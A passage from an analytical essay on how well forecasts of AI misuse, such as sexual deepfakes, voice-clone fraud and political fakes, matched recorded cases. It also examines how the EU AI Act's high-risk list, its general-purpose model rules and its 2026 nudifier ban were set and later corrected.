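Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019. It classed 96 percent as pornographic, and only women appeared in those. School pupils have since made fake nude pictures of classmates, and businesses have sold "undressing" services, which the EU banned this month. Among the harassment cases that involved sexual imagery, Marchal and colleagues found only female victims. Offenders also use AI to make images of child abuse. According to the workshop report *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, researchers took 3,512 such images from one forum and judged 90 percent realistic enough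 to fall under the same law as real ones.

Fraud was the other main use, and forecasters did expect it. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a 2019 literature review, linked AI impersonation to theft from banks. That year, fraudsters used a clone of a manager's voice to take €220,000 from a British firm. According to *Warning*, a study of how well people detect fake speech, others asked a bank manager in Hong Kong for $35 million in 2020 and got $400,000 before he noticed something was wrong.

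The UCL delegates thought impersonation would be hard to defeat, and later tests support that view. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time.

Political deepfakes did appear, including calls before a 2024 primary election in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Marchal and colleagues recorded 66 entries for attempts to influence opinion and 31 for sexual imagery of adults and children. Most of the political cases, however, used emotive pictures of subjects such as war or urban decay, not fake speeches.

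How well the forecasts match the recorded cases depends on how the cases are counted. Counting news reports gives more weight to political fakes than counting videos, most of which are pornographic, because a fake recording of a president is news everywhere and a fake nude of a schoolgirl usually isn't. Neither count measures harm, and a single well-timed political fake could matter more than thousands of videos that nobody believes. The forecasters were therefore not wrong to worry about politics, but they left out pornography, which was already the most common use when they wrote.

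The mix of participants is part of the explanation. None of the fields represented at the Oxford workshop deals with sexual abuse. The UCL workshop did include police officers, but its organisers acknowledged that anxieties at the time about elections and disinformation had influenced the rankings. The delegates also gave higher rankings to crimes that one criminal could commit against many people, and rated AI-assisted stalking low because it targets individuals. That distinction doesn't fit sexual deepfakes, because a single app can serve hundreds of thousands of users, even though each user may target only one person.

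### What counting cases leaves out

A company can only count the misuse it notices. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public information. If a company bans 300 accounts in one year and 600 in the next, misuse may not have grown. There would be 1,500 offenders in both years if the company caught 20 percent of them in the first and 40 percent in the second. Companies seldom know what share of offenders they catch.

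Each AI company also sees only the use of its own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who appeared to use several companies' models for one operation. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any company. This matters particularly for sexual imagery. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began offering it under supervision.

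Public databases have a different weakness. Volunteers enter the reports in the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, so its totals depend on press coverage and on how much time the volunteers have.

Safeguards prevent some of the misuse that was forecast, which makes the forecast look wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. That refusal was recorded, but there is no record of people who never asked because they expected to be refused.

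OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest version of GPT-2 probably made little difference. Students built similar models before OpenAI released it, and no wave of abuse followed the full release in November 2019. This resembles what happened when the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on genetic engineering. It suggests that the fear was exaggerated for GPT-2, which could not reliably write convincing messages without a person checking them, but it is weak evidence about later models.

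Counting recorded cases is least useful for rare disasters. AI misuse has not caused a catastrophe in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared. If the yearly risk p were constant, the formula for accident-free genetic experiments would become (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.53. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a yearly risk of one in two at 95% confidence. The risk has also changed, because the models have changed. Anthropic's cases of attempted biological misuse show that some people try, but not whether they would have succeeded.

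### Capability tests

Counting incidents can't settle such questions, so companies and governments directly test what models can do. In December 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could do in a test network.

Such a test can show much better than a workshop whether the technology works, but it can't show who will use the model to attack a real company.

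*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) explains why capability tests are necessary but not sufficient. It proposes testing at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model makes false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product presents them, and the effect on public trust depends on factors such as whether there are reliable fact-checkers.

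Capability tests often forecast misuse better when a model fails them than when it passes. If a model fails a well-designed test even with help, people are unlikely to do much harm of that kind with it soon, whatever their motives. A pass doesn't show whether people will use the capability. Capability tests would also have helped little in forecasting deepfakes, because the ability to swap faces was already public in 2017. Forecasters needed to ask who would want to use it and against whom.

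### Helping developers name more harms

Lists of past harms might help people anticipate new ones. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) is a searchable catalogue of about 5,700 harmful consequences of digital technology. A language model extracted them from technology magazines and sorted them by the part of life they affected. Nine computer scientists listed the harms they could think of in a field such as social media, then searched online, and then used the catalogue. With the catalogue, they added seven more on average. In a second study, six researchers looked for harms relevant to their own projects. Each found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

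The samples are very small, and the researchers counted the harms people added after working from memory and a search engine, so some of the gain may reflect extra time. The studies also measured only the number and variety of harms named, not whether the longer lists anticipated later harms better. A stronger test would give one group a catalogue that stopped at a past date, give another group none, and compare the harms each group listed with what happened afterwards.

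Such a catalogue can only contain harms that have already been reported. It could still have included sexual deepfakes, which the technology press had covered by December 2017. Getting developers to use the catalogue may be harder. Pang and colleagues cite interviews with 20 computer scientists, none of whom actively used existing tools for thinking about the consequences of their work.

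## The EU AI Act's list of risky uses

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that would classify AI systems by their uses. Its officials therefore had to decide in advance which uses were dangerous. Readers can ignore the gaps in an ordinary technology assessment, but companies would have to follow this one, and any dangerous uses it missed would stay off the list until lawmakers changed the law.

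The proposal banned AI that harms people by manipulating them without their awareness or by exploiting a weakness such as a child's age. It also banned general scoring of citizens' trustworthiness by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. "High-risk" uses would stay legal, but suppliers would have to meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight before selling a system. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and anyone who published deepfakes would have to label them. The Commission left everything else to voluntary codes.

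### How the Commission chose the uses

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) explains how officials chose the high-risk uses. AI that served as a safety part of a product counted automatically if the product already needed an outside inspection, as many medical devices do. For other uses, officials started with 132 examples collected by ISO, the international standards organisation, and added suggestions from the European Parliament, a public consultation and other sources. They then applied ten criteria, including how widely people used a system or were about to use it, whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, and whether the people it affected could opt out.

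The resulting list covered eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control and justice. Within them, the Commission named specific uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, and deciding who gets a loan or a welfare benefit.

The criteria favour existing uses, because a use that nobody has tried scores badly on the first two. The Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm was scarce even for existing uses. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that AI was already used in policing in more than half of the member states. The list was closer to a survey of current practice than to a forecast, so it was likely to miss new uses, as the Office of Technology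 Assessment's 1982 list for electronic mail had.

Officials considered making each supplier judge its own system against general criteria, and accepted that this could catch high-risk uses missing from their list. They rejected the idea because companies would not know whether the rules applied to them. They also decided against several bans that more than 60 civil society groups had requested, including one on predictive policing, because they thought safeguards would be enough. The final Act partly reversed that decision by banning predictions, made from a profile alone, that a person will commit a crime.

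Only the labelling rule covered sexual deepfakes, although they were already the most common kind of deepfake. A footnote in the assessment links to a British review of the law on non-consensual sexual images, but the accompanying text mentions only labels, election campaigns and impersonation. A label does little for the victim of a fake nude, who usually suffers whether or not viewers know the picture is fake.

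### Models without an intended purpose

Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on the purpose its supplier intended. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the customer decides whether to use it to write a poem or screen job applicants.

Such models already existed when the Act was proposed. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, in June 2020. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the omission to a Commission policy paper of February 2020 and the debates before it, which concerned statistical software such as the risk scores in American courts and Cambridge Analytica's profiles of voters. The policy paper had fixed officials' approach by the time they wrote the proposal.

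Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and others warned of the gap in a consultation in August 2021, four months after the proposal. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. A compromise text from that month (Council of the EU, 2021) had already added digital infrastructure to the high-risk list. France took up the question of general-purpose AI in 2022.

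OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at about the time the Council agreed that suppliers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. AlgoSoc's *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) pointed out a loophole in the draft that let suppliers avoid the high-risk rules by telling customers in the instructions not to use the system for anything high-risk. It argued that nobody could predict the risks of such models, and that suppliers should monitor them continually instead of relying on a list that was hard to change.

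Parliament proposed a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models in June 2023. Negotiators settled the matter that December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Every supplier must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and summarise the training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. These rules depend mainly on what a model can do, so officials don't need to know in advance what people will use it for.

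The EU published the Act in July 2024. The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

### How the Act can correct itself

Under the Act, the Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses without a new law, as long as neither Parliament nor the Council objects. A new use has to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding an area or a ban requires legislation.

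Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep collecting data on how their systems perform after release. If a system causes serious harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, the supplier must report it to a national authority, normally within 15 days. For the listed uses, these duties should produce much better evidence than the Commission had in 2021. But they can't reveal a dangerous use missing from the list, because nobody has to monitor or report it. The exception is the most capable general-purpose models, whose suppliers must report serious incidents whatever the use.

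The main way of looking for missing uses is a yearly review, in which the Commission must assess whether the high-risk uses and the bans need changing. The first resulting report, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials had consulted member states, received 547 replies to a public consultation, and looked through incident databases. The main database, run by the OECD, held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from news coverage.

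Slightly more than 10 percent of respondents wanted more bans, and about 20 percent wanted to extend the high-risk list. Most member states that expressed a view saw no need to change either list, arguing that it was too early because enforcement had not begun. That is a sensible reason to leave existing entries alone but a poor reason not to add new ones, since enforcing the ban on social scoring, for example, would teach regulators nothing about AI companions.

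One member state and many respondents raised chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. The Commission found that most therapy chatbots would not fit any listed high-risk use, and that the Act's bans might already cover the most harmful ones. It decided to monitor these chatbots and collect more evidence.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised pictures of people without their consent. In March, members of Parliament used the bill to correct the Act's list of bans by adding AI "nudifier" apps, and negotiators agreed on the ban in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes it as a response to the outrage over the Grok pictures. The amendment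 entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A supplier breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition brings back some of the approach that the Commission rejected in 2021, since suppliers must anticipate misuse of their own systems.

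People who use a system are liable only if they set out to make such material. The Act generally excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban probably doesn't cover a pupil who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home. That is left to criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive already requires member states to criminalise publishing such images in serious cases. The ban works mainly by making the apps harder to offer.

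The legislators justified the change by citing developments since they adopted the Act, including the widespread use of these systems, although this use of AI was not new.

The same amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 for the eight areas, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. In 2021 the Commission had counted on technical standards to keep the law up to date.

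Foreseeing a use has not led to earlier regulation. The Commission put software that sorts job applicants on its list in April 2021, but the duties for it will start 79 months later. Rules already apply to general-purpose models and nudification apps, neither of which it had foreseen. The delay also weakens the correction mechanisms, because monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems can't produce much evidence until the high-risk rules apply. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

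### Failed foresight or a process that adapted

Boine and Rolnick compare adding general-purpose models to a law built around intended purposes to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They argue that officials failed to account for a technology that was already available. Uuk replies that the EU heard the warnings and rewrote the bill, and that it now has an AI Office with more than 125 staff to keep the rules current. He has a stake in this account because he helped shape the rules for general-purpose models as the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, but the dates support him. Both accounts of the past can be right, since Boine and Rolnick are judging the April 2021 proposal and Uuk is judging the negotiations that followed.

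If poor foresight is the main problem, the next use that nobody listed will spread for years, and the law will change only after a scandal. If the process adapts well, the yearly review should pick up early warnings of such a use, and corrections should get faster. The table shows how many months each correction took, up to the date the new rule applied.

| What the list missed | Since it first appeared | Since a warning in an EU consultation | Since it became big news |
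|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 62 (GPT-3, June 2020) | 48 (August 2021) | 32 (ChatGPT, November 2022) |
| Nudification tools | About 108 (first sexual deepfakes, late 2017) | 17 (July 2025) | 11 (Grok, January 2026) |

The last two columns suggest that corrections are getting faster. The 17 months understate the delay, though, because the Commission could have read about sexual deepfakes years before anyone mentioned them in that consultation. Earlier EU laws took longer to correct. *LLMs meet the AI Act* (Pagallo, 2025) gives two examples. New services such as PayPal soon made a 2000 directive on electronic money obsolete, but legislators didn't replace it until 2009, and a 2008 regulation covering drones lasted until 2018. Pagallo also warns that a law revised too often can't provide certainty.

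Both corrections to the AI Act depended on timing. ChatGPT appeared while the original bill was still under negotiation, and the Grok scandal broke about two months after the Commission had proposed an amendment for other reasons. The yearly review contributed little to the nudification ban, since the Commission published its report 13 days after negotiators had agreed on the ban. If ChatGPT had come out in 2025, the EU would have had to start a new law. The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force and the amendment took eight, so a new law might take somewhere between the two once proposed.

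AI companions are already a test of the two readings. A member state raised therapy chatbots in the consultation that began in May 2025. If the EU had acted on them as fast as it did on nudification tools, a rule would have applied by October 2026. At the pace of the general-purpose rules, it would apply in May 2029. So far the Act requires only that users be told they are talking to a chatbot. That rule was in the 2021 proposal and took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It probably won't prevent much attachment, since people confided in ELIZA even when they knew it was a program.

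The evidence better supports the more hopeful reading for uses that resemble those on the list. Respondents also complained about AI in debt collection, which the Commission thinks could fall within an existing area. If so, and if the evidence of harm is strong enough, the Commission can add that use itself. For a use outside the eight areas, the record so far suggests that the EU will act after a scandal, but quickly only if a suitable bill is already before Parliament. The Commission does not have to review the eight areas until August 2028.
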